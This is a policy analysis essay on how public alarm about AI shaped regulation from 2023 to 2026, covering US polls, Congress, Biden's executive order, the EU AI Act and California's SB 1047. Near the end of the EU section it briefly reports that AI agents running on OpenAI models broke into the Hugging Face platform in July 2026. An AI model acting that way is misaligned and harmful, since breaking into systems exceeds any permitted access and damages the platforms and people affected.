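In late September, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, which gave candidates some reason to pay attention to the issue. But that question asked only about AI. When pollsters asked voters to weigh several issues, the economy came first in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026). Three weeks later, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were in the lead. Just before the November elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described another national survey in which the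 economy and living costs were well ahead of AI.

Concern about AI clearly rose during 2026, and the issue probably became more salient too, but not enough to be a leading one in the election. These polls used different questions and lists of issues, so they don't measure the change precisely. Some of the new concern was about matters other than catastrophic risk. One poll that EconoTimes cited found 72 per cent opposed to an AI data centre in their community, and people angry about a local data centre may demand planning rules without caring how a company tests its models.

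More public attention to AI would not necessarily help a bill. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, started from the observation that AI had not become strongly polarising. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology did not predict support for regulation. Hatz and colleagues, however, found Republican officials consistently less supportive of many specific policies, and warned that public opinion could eventually divide along the usual lines for and against regulation. Voters may agree about AI partly because politicians have given them little reason to disagree so far, and that agreement could end if alarm made AI a leading election issue.

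### Whose attention opens a window?

A forecast may be able to open a policy window without persuading the average voter, so these experiments need not discourage people who hope that short timelines will produce law. Birkland's account of disasters gave a large role to the groups that mobilise afterwards, and those can be small. If a warning turned one in a hundred American adults into active campaigners, there would be more than two million of them, but a survey group of 610 would include only about six, too few to change the result.

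The earlier cases also suggest that officials can act before the public demands it, as Kefauver did with the drug industry. Broad public support makes it safer for a politician to propose a rule. Blocking one becomes risky when the public is paying close attention to the issue, as opponents of Sarbanes's bill found after WorldCom.

In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, three-quarters of local officials wanted government to regulate AI. But over the two surveys combined, 57 per cent thought their own government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54 per cent did not feel well enough informed to make them. In Kingdon's terms, many had accepted that there was a problem but did not have a proposal they were ready to adopt. Local officials have little power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and Hatz and colleagues caution that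 the results may not apply to state or federal politicians.

A better test of how urgency affects policy windows would give Menon and Zhang's three dates to state and federal legislators, check whether the legislators believed them, and ask how they would vote on an actual bill. It should also let them choose a subsidy for faster AI development instead of the bill, to test the race logic described earlier.

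## Washington after ChatGPT, 2023–2025

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the people who wrote American AI policy seldom mentioned harm that AI had already done. Schiff studied 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 and counted 274 references to focusing events, meaning events that might have drawn officials' attention to AI. His definition was looser than Birkland's and included technical advances, military developments and victories by game-playing programs. About 96 per cent of the references were to economic, geopolitical or technical events. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although newspapers had covered wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. The documents also rarely mentioned public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

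Schiff did all the coding himself, and most of the documents came from the executive branch, so his count may understate how much members of Congress cared about scandals. Most of the proposals he found were for research money, better access to data and more skilled workers. Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents but rarely led to a specific measure. When alarm about AI rose in 2023, Washington had well-developed plans for speeding up the technology but very few for restraining it.

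### The spring of 2023

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. They wanted all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm, and official tracking of the most capable systems and the largest computing clusters.

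No leading laboratory paused after the 2023 letter. Berg's 1974 letter had worked better, probably because he and his colleagues offered to stop their own experiments and most of their field depended on a single public funder. The 2023 letter was mostly a request for competing companies to stop at the same time.

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee and suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". The law firm Pillsbury noted that at least four senators, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a new federal AI agency.

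Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". This is good evidence that the surge of attention put AI on the Senate's agenda, but the senators had very different worries. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, thought Congress had failed on social media and now had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". But he also listed harms he had already seen, such as voice-cloning fraud and the harassment of women, and called mass unemployment perhaps his "biggest nightmare". Dick Durbin reminded his colleagues that the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

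Two weeks later, the heads of the leading laboratories, including Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed their own one-sentence warning. The statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement contained no proposal, so executives could endorse it without committing themselves to any law.

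### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, then held a series of private meetings on AI. More than 60 senators came to the first, on 13 September 2023, along with Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and other guests. When Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, they all raised their hands. But Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reported that they disagreed on how to do it, including on a proposal by Blumenthal and Hawley for a federal agency to license some AI systems. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) described immediate action as unlikely, partly because Congress was heading into a budget fight.

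The leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that July. Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule, cited these pledges as a reason to legislate, which counts against the possibility that they took the place of a law. In Senate Democrats' *Transcript*, he argues that "rogue companies" would ignore such promises and pull everyone else down, so only government could provide guardrails. The pledges may still have made other senators less eager to act.

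In May 2024, after nine forums and a year after Altman's testimony, Schumer and three colleagues published a 31-page report (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). It proposed no specific legislation (The Washington Times, 2024). Its most concrete goal was $32 billion for AI by 2026, which matched the figure in a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (Michigan Public, 2024). Alarm about ChatGPT had revived a spending plan that predated it, much as Kingdon would have expected, since the plan was ready when no licensing system was.

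Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), counted 204 AI bills introduced by individual members of Congress between 2021 and 2024, very few of which passed. He found hardly any from before 2021 and thought ChatGPT caused the surge. The bills covered subjects from healthcare to government efficiency, their language was more often positive about AI than negative, and most were clearly not attempts to restrain frontier models. Ha sorted them by computer from short summaries, which could miss important provisions.

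### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14110, a long list of instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful systems. The order also set temporary reporting thresholds until the department chose its own.

| Who had to report | Threshold | What they had to report |
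|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training plans, protection of the model against theft, results of safety tests |
| Developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| Owners of large computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | Location and total computing power |

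An operation is one step of arithmetic, and the total used in training is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. A company can estimate this total before training starts, so it is more convenient than a test of the finished model. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The reporting duty was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, while the far lower threshold for biology covered smaller systems that might help someone make a weapon.

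Biden needed an existing statute that allowed him to demand this information, so he used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) concluded that he was most likely relying on Title VII, which lets the government compel companies to provide information. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that an order concerned partly with discrimination and lost jobs was using a Cold War defence law. Biden also planned a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. For that he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.

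The reporting duty was binding but modest, and federal alarm about frontier models produced no stronger rule in these years. Companies had to disclose their safety test results, though the order did not forbid them to release a model that had done badly. This was a sensible first step because officials lacked reliable information about what the companies were building, reports cost little to produce, and the Commerce Department could change the thresholds as the technology advanced.

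Any president could cancel the order, as the Congressional Research Service warned six weeks after Biden signed it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule, which would have been harder to undo, but did not finish it in time. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, less than 15 months after it was signed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 AI order resemble those in Biden's.

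### The same forecast as a reason to race China

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traces the change of mood to the last months of Biden's term. In October 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged the United States in a speech to invest in AI at full speed to strengthen its position against China. Trump went much further, presenting regulation as a way to lose a global contest. Three days after taking office, he signed an order aimed at removing policies that acted as barriers to innovation. The companies' positions changed too. Within fifteen months of Altman's testimony, OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models.

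The race argument adds two claims to the belief that very powerful AI is near. One is that the first country to build such AI will gain a large and perhaps permanent military and economic advantage. The other is that American rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones. If both are true, a given delay does more harm the sooner powerful AI is expected. A six-month pause uses up less than 2 per cent of the remaining time if powerful AI is thirty years away, but a quarter if it is two years away.

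Supporters of regulation usually dispute the claim about advantage. They argue that if nobody can reliably control a very powerful system, the country that builds it first gains nothing worth having. They add that a verifiable pause covering "all key actors", as the pause letter's signatories wanted, would have slowed Chinese companies too. Neither argument depends on when powerful AI will arrive, so persuading an official that it is close won't determine whether the official supports regulation.

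Worry about China is also a much stronger argument against some rules than others. A moratorium delays development, but sending the Commerce Department a report on a model takes almost no time and gives the government information it would want in a race. Biden's order rested on a defence statute partly for that reason, and Altman had told the senators that "US leadership is critical" while asking them for regulation. Worry about China is therefore compatible with a good deal of regulation, and it doesn't fully explain why Trump dropped the reporting duty.

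Party politics explains some of it. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and the new administration was cutting regulation in many fields unrelated to AI. The race argument also did not originate with forecasts that AI was close. Schiff found geopolitical competition in 37 of his 63 documents, all of which predate ChatGPT. Belief that AI was close probably made an established argument more persuasive, and the change of government gave power to people who already favoured it. The argument was still influential in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* reports that Trump put off signing an AI order in May 2026 because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness.

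### Congress declines to stop the states

With no federal law on frontier models, the states were free to write their own rules. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote, including a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulated AI. Supporters argued that companies could not compete with China while obeying fifty sets of rules. Critics said that Congress was cancelling the states' protections without offering any of its own.

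In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with him that exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. She then decided that the exemptions were too weak and moved to delete the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

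Many senators voted against the moratorium to defend their own states' laws, so the vote doesn't show that they supported regulating frontier models. Republican governors and attorneys general had also lobbied against the moratorium, making the coalition broader than earlier state politics would have predicted. In the Niskanen interviews, Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado said that states under full Democratic control had been more likely to adopt AI laws between 2018 and 2022. The vote left states able to pass binding rules but did not create one.

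Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of broadband money, and called for a national law to override state ones. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) advised clients that the order lacked the force of law and that state laws would probably stay in effect. A statute had let Biden demand information from companies, but none let Trump cancel state laws, so preemption still depended on Congress, which took it up again in 2026.

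### Did the window open too early?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) offers an explanation that applies to both parties. He thinks ChatGPT opened a policy window before AI had done much large-scale harm, so advocates of safety rules had to ask for laws about models that did not exist yet, such as ones that could help with a major cyberattack or deceive their users.

Leicht sees two problems with this. First, campaigners needed vivid scenarios to justify strict rules, and politicians remembered the scenarios better than the qualifications that came with them. Some politicians came to believe that AI would very soon help people make biological weapons, and the campaigners lost credibility when early tests suggested that the danger was still limited. Second, companies feel the burden of a preventive rule at once, but nobody's life visibly improves if it works. Opponents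 organised against the bills, and Leicht expected them to be better prepared the next time. He would have used the opportunity to build expert bodies such as the AI safety institutes, and saved the fight over binding rules until the dangers were easier to see.

The account fits Congress in 2023 quite well, because the risks that most worried the signatories of the extinction statement had not yet harmed anyone. But Biden's reporting duty was also a rule for future technology, and it was easy enough to adopt within a year of ChatGPT's release. The difficulty seems to lie mainly in strict rules for future systems. Leicht's alternative proved fragile as well. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the American AI Safety Institute.

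Leicht admits that his advice is weaker if AI's capabilities jump suddenly, because a catastrophe might then come without an earlier, smaller warning. Someone who expects such a jump has good reason to act on a poor political opportunity rather than wait for a better one.

The AI Now Institute makes a different complaint, that talk of extinction in 2023 drew attention away from harms people were already suffering and brought officials closer to the companies. Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence that such talk distracted the public from present harms, though officials may have reacted differently. Schumer and Biden both talked about present harms alongside future ones. But on fake sexual images of real people, Biden's order called only for a report on available tools and practices and for guidance based on it.

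### A law against fake intimate images

Congress passed a binding law on fake nude images made with AI. In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used an AI tool to turn photographs of his classmates into fake nudes and shared them online. One of the girls, who was 14, and her mother took the case to Cruz, who introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not act before the session ended. Both chambers approved it in 2025, the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, three days before the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

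The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether they are real or made by AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't. Congress gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure.

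Of everything Washington did about AI in these years, this bill most resembles the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, because the harm came before the law. But it also had advantages that a licensing system lacked. It put most of the blame on individual offenders, large technology companies supported it, the president's wife campaigned for it, and nobody could argue that it would help China. So the contrast with frontier models does not prove that the bill passed because the harm was visible.

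The case of children's safety on social media suggests that visible harm isn't enough to produce binding law. Durbin told the hearing in May 2023 that online child abuse had gone almost two decades without Congress's attention. Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms responsible for how their design affects children, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The House never voted on it that session, and it had not become law by the end of 2025. The platforms had much more to lose from that bill than from a duty to take down fake nudes.

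The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a reasonably good rule for the harm that prompted it, because victims most need the pictures to disappear quickly. Its removal procedure is the weakest part. Digital rights groups objected that the Act has no penalty for false complaints, and a platform with 48 hours to decide may well delete lawful material to be safe. The Act regulates the people who misuse AI and the sites that host the results, but it requires nothing of the developers whose models can produce such images, even though almost every member of Congress wanted to stop the harm.

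## The EU AI Act: late additions and later delays

The European Union (EU) regulates developers of AI models through its AI Act, although the first draft barely covered them. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators were therefore already considering the bill when alarm about AI spread in 2023, just as a drug bill was already before the US Congress when the elixir deaths occurred in 1937.

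### A bill about uses of AI

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Companies could sell high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams, if they met requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Makers of limited-risk systems such as chatbots mainly had to tell people they were dealing with a machine. All other systems, the great majority, faced no new duties.

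This approach came from the EU's product safety laws, which regulate products such as lifts, toys and medical devices according to their intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, since it can write advertisements, screen job applicants or help with a cyberattack. Under the draft, a company that built a hiring tool on such a model would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, even though only the model's developer knew how the model was trained. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared fitting general-purpose AI into this design to putting a square peg in a round hole.

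Officials had noticed the gap before ChatGPT. The Council of the EU, where member governments' ministers vote on laws, settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for the chatbot to have had much influence. The Council's text already covered general-purpose AI, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), it left the Commission to specify later how the high-risk rules would apply. Companies had already been lobbying on the question too. OpenAI told EU officials in September 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, and the employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

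### What ChatGPT changed

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recall in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. By March 2023, Fortune wrote that it had made the draft AI Act's approach look "somewhat antiquated". In April, twelve members of the European Parliament publicly answered the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns, and promised to use the AI Act to write rules for very powerful AI. The twelve included Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the Parliament's two lead negotiators, which is direct evidence that the alarm reached the people drafting the law.

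The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It put duties on developers of "foundation models", large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers of any size would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register their models in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

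By November the largest governments were resisting binding rules for foundation models. French and German officials rejected them at a meeting on 10 November, and France, Germany and Italy soon proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, whose advisers included a former French minister for digital affairs, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The argument against binding rules was a European form of race logic, in which regulation would leave Europe dependent on American models. Then OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November and took him back within days. Benifei said the drama showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements.

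Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 6 December and reached a deal late on 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks. They settled the model rules on the first night and spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition. The compromise imposed light duties on all developers and heavier ones on developers of the most powerful models. It also let companies use a code of practice to show compliance, which preserved part of the French, German and Italian idea but attached it to a binding law.

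Alarm about AI and the June 2024 European Parliament election both put pressure on negotiators to finish. Without a deal before the election, the bill would have had to wait for the new members. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

### Duties for developers, and a number

Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested them, give companies that build on the models the information they need, follow a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training material. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, must also test the models with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks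 these rules up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, a power that Biden's reporting rule did not include.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. GPT-4 probably fell between the two thresholds, which would mean the European rule covered at least one model already on sale.

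This threshold is the best evidence for the claim that the rules were rushed. It entered the bill in the last weeks of a three-year process, and the Commission's 2021 impact assessment had not considered rules of this kind. It also became outdated quickly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists and a signatory of the pause letter, also supported a revision. By the following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months.

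As computing power gets cheaper, developers of fairly ordinary models will exceed a fixed compute threshold and have to meet duties meant for the most dangerous models. As training methods improve, a developer may also build a dangerous model while staying below the threshold.

Defenders of the Act can reply that legislators expected this. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It also requires the Commission to update the threshold by delegated act when technical progress makes that necessary. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months, whereas repeating the full legislative process could take years. Romano wanted emergency financial laws to give regulators similar room to adjust.

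So far the Commission has been slow to use the power. Its research centre published six studies in October 2025, some on the threshold (summarised in MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025)). According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note then listed a review among the year's priorities but put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text in force since July 2026, still says 10^25.

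Delegation can therefore leave a hastily chosen threshold in place for years if nobody presses the official in charge to change it. It also gives a rule's opponents another chance to weaken it, and two of the governments that had resisted the model rules in 2023 were among those asking for a higher threshold. Still, a badly set threshold is a less serious mistake than the ban on executive loans in Sarbanes–Oxley. A developer above the threshold mostly has to do extra testing and paperwork, and the Commission can correct the number without new legislation.

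### Leaving the details to a code

The lawmakers also left open how a developer should assess and reduce systemic risk. From autumn 2024, thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, led nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups in writing a code of practice. They missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 and finished on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for models began. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and lists four specific dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

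Critics can fairly complain that the Parliament voted for a duty before anybody knew what it would involve, and that the companies then helped define it. The law is also unclear in places. Christoph Winter, general editor of a legal commentary on the model rules, told LawAI that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Signing the code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

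But a company that refuses to sign the code still has the duties. Under the text reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had told companies outside the code to expect more scrutiny. This makes the code much stronger than the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House, and stronger than the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were for private firms. In this case, delegation also moved the hardest technical questions to experts who knew more than the final negotiators and had most of a year to work on the code, far longer than the negotiators spent on the model rules.

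The arrangement has no obvious next stage, though. Under the Act, the code is a stopgap until official technical standards exist, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for models. In July 2026 the EU also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general legal validity, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect".

### The Digital Omnibus

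In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules and the rules for AI models. The European Commission refused, and the model rules took effect on 2 August as planned. But on 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill that would postpone the high-risk rules until supporting standards were ready, or until fixed dates at the latest.

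The Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and turned the final dates into fixed starting dates. The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation was published on 24 July, barely a week before the old deadline, as the law firm Garrigues notes in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

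| Rules | In the 2021 proposal? | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Yes | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | Yes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | No | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
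| High-risk uses such as hiring and exams | Yes | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Yes | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for making intimate images without consent or child abuse material | No | None | December 2026 |

The EU thus postponed the core of the original proposal by 12 to 16 months but did not delay the model duties that were added late. Of the late additions, it delayed only the marking rule, by four months and only for older systems. In December 2026, a developer of a frontier model will have to comply with the Act in full, unless the model was on sale before August 2025, in which case the developer has until August 2027. A company selling software that rejects job applicants will still have a year before the high-risk rules apply.

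The high-risk delay will also have permanent effects. A high-risk system on sale before the starting date is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus as adopted, further copies of the same model are also exempt. A company that begins selling a hiring tool in November 2027 may never have to meet the high-risk requirements for that tool. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

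Alarm again led lawmakers to add a rule to a bill already under way, though this bill was meant to relax the Act. Around the turn of 2026, Musk's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. The Commission's proposal had not included a ban on such systems, but the adopted text added one, citing an "urgent need". Developers may not sell a system that foreseeably produces these images unless it has reasonable safeguards. The rule covers the companies that the TAKE IT DOWN Act left out, and lawmakers wrote it in a few months.

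### Why the original parts were late

Missing standards are the best explanation for which rules the EU delayed. The high-risk requirements are broad, and companies were supposed to rely on detailed technical standards to meet them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission requested these from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, and that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. National governments also fell behind. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point for market supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The model duties did not depend on these standards or national authorities, because a single office in Brussels supervises a small number of developers.

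The two sets of rules required different things, and the late additions were easier to put into practice, so the contrast doesn't show that alarm produces more durable rules than deliberation. It does count against the claim that the hurried part of a law will fail first. The alarm may even have slowed the original parts slightly, since the standards bodies were working from a text that negotiators did not settle until the end of 2023.

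Lobbying had some influence, but the companies that asked for a pause in July 2025 also wanted one for the model rules and did not get it. American pressure explains even less of the pattern. The model rules kept their dates even though most of the developers they cover are American and Trump's administration was attacking European digital laws throughout this period. Industry could also affect the timetable indirectly, because company employees do much of the work on the standards committees, but that alone is not evidence that they stalled the work.

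Worry about Europe's competitiveness had been growing since Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on the subject in September 2024. That worry explains the parts of the Omnibus that have little to do with missing standards. The EU lowered the maximum fines for mid-sized companies, softened a duty to train staff in the use of AI, and moved most machinery out of the Act's main requirements into a separate law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and thinks the EU did far too little to loosen them. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. If competitiveness had been the main motive, the EU would probably have cut the rules more deeply. More likely, the unfinished standards made a delay hard to avoid, while the new political climate made it easy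 to pass and encouraged lawmakers to loosen other rules at the same time.

### What the alarm contributed

AI was on the EU's agenda well before ChatGPT, and a binding law would almost certainly have passed without it. Alarm about ChatGPT moved general-purpose models from a placeholder in the bill to the centre of the negotiations, and led to a separate chapter on them with penalties. ChatGPT had caused no disaster, so the Act is a better precedent than the drug laws for people who want rules against harms that are still forecasts. It mattered a great deal that the EU already had a bill in progress, since the US had the same shock in the same months but no comparable bill to amend.

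The model rules had an early test in July 2026, when AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Gao reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Developers of models with systemic risk had been required to report serious incidents for almost a year. But OpenAI may not have had to report this one, because the Act's definition of a serious incident centres on deaths, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. That definition grew out of the 2021 draft, which was written with products that injure their users in mind, and the late chapter on models borrowed it. The problem came from adding rules to an existing bill, which is a more specific fault than haste.

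The duties suit the risks reasonably well, and officials have begun to enforce them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra questions for models that pose systemic risk. But the office may have too few staff to judge the answers. Soares found that it had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that its request for 38 more still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

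## California's frontier AI bills, 2024–2026

California began writing its own rules for frontier models while Congress was still discussing them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a strict bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later, Newsom signed a milder Wiener bill, SB 53. In September 2026, amid national alarm over AI, he signed two more bills, both about the people who audit AI systems. Because the same governor decided on all four bills, the changes between them show fairly well how urgency and opposition affected the rules.

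### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, as well as some costly modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered damage on that scale caused by an AI acting with little human oversight, if the same act would be a crime for a person.

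Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol with a testing procedure, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping training and every copy of the model the developer controlled, though not copies that other people had downloaded. Before releasing the model or putting it to use, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable. This ban went much further than Biden's executive order, which had only made companies report their test results.

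Many of the bill's supporters thought severe harm might be close. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups behind the bill, warned in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic, after obtaining some of the amendments it had asked for, concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who feared it would harm academic research and openly shared models.

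### A veto by someone who shared the alarm

Newsom accepted much of the argument from urgency. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

He objected mainly to how the bill selected models. A law aimed only at the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a "false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where a model was used and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

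Newsom's point about small models is reasonable, but it is a better argument for extending a law than for vetoing it, and the law he signed a year later uses the same 10^26 threshold. The two decisions could still be consistent, since a threshold that misses some dangerous models does less harm in a disclosure law, which nobody would mistake for a guarantee of safety. But SB 1047's demanding duties and the opposition they provoked probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

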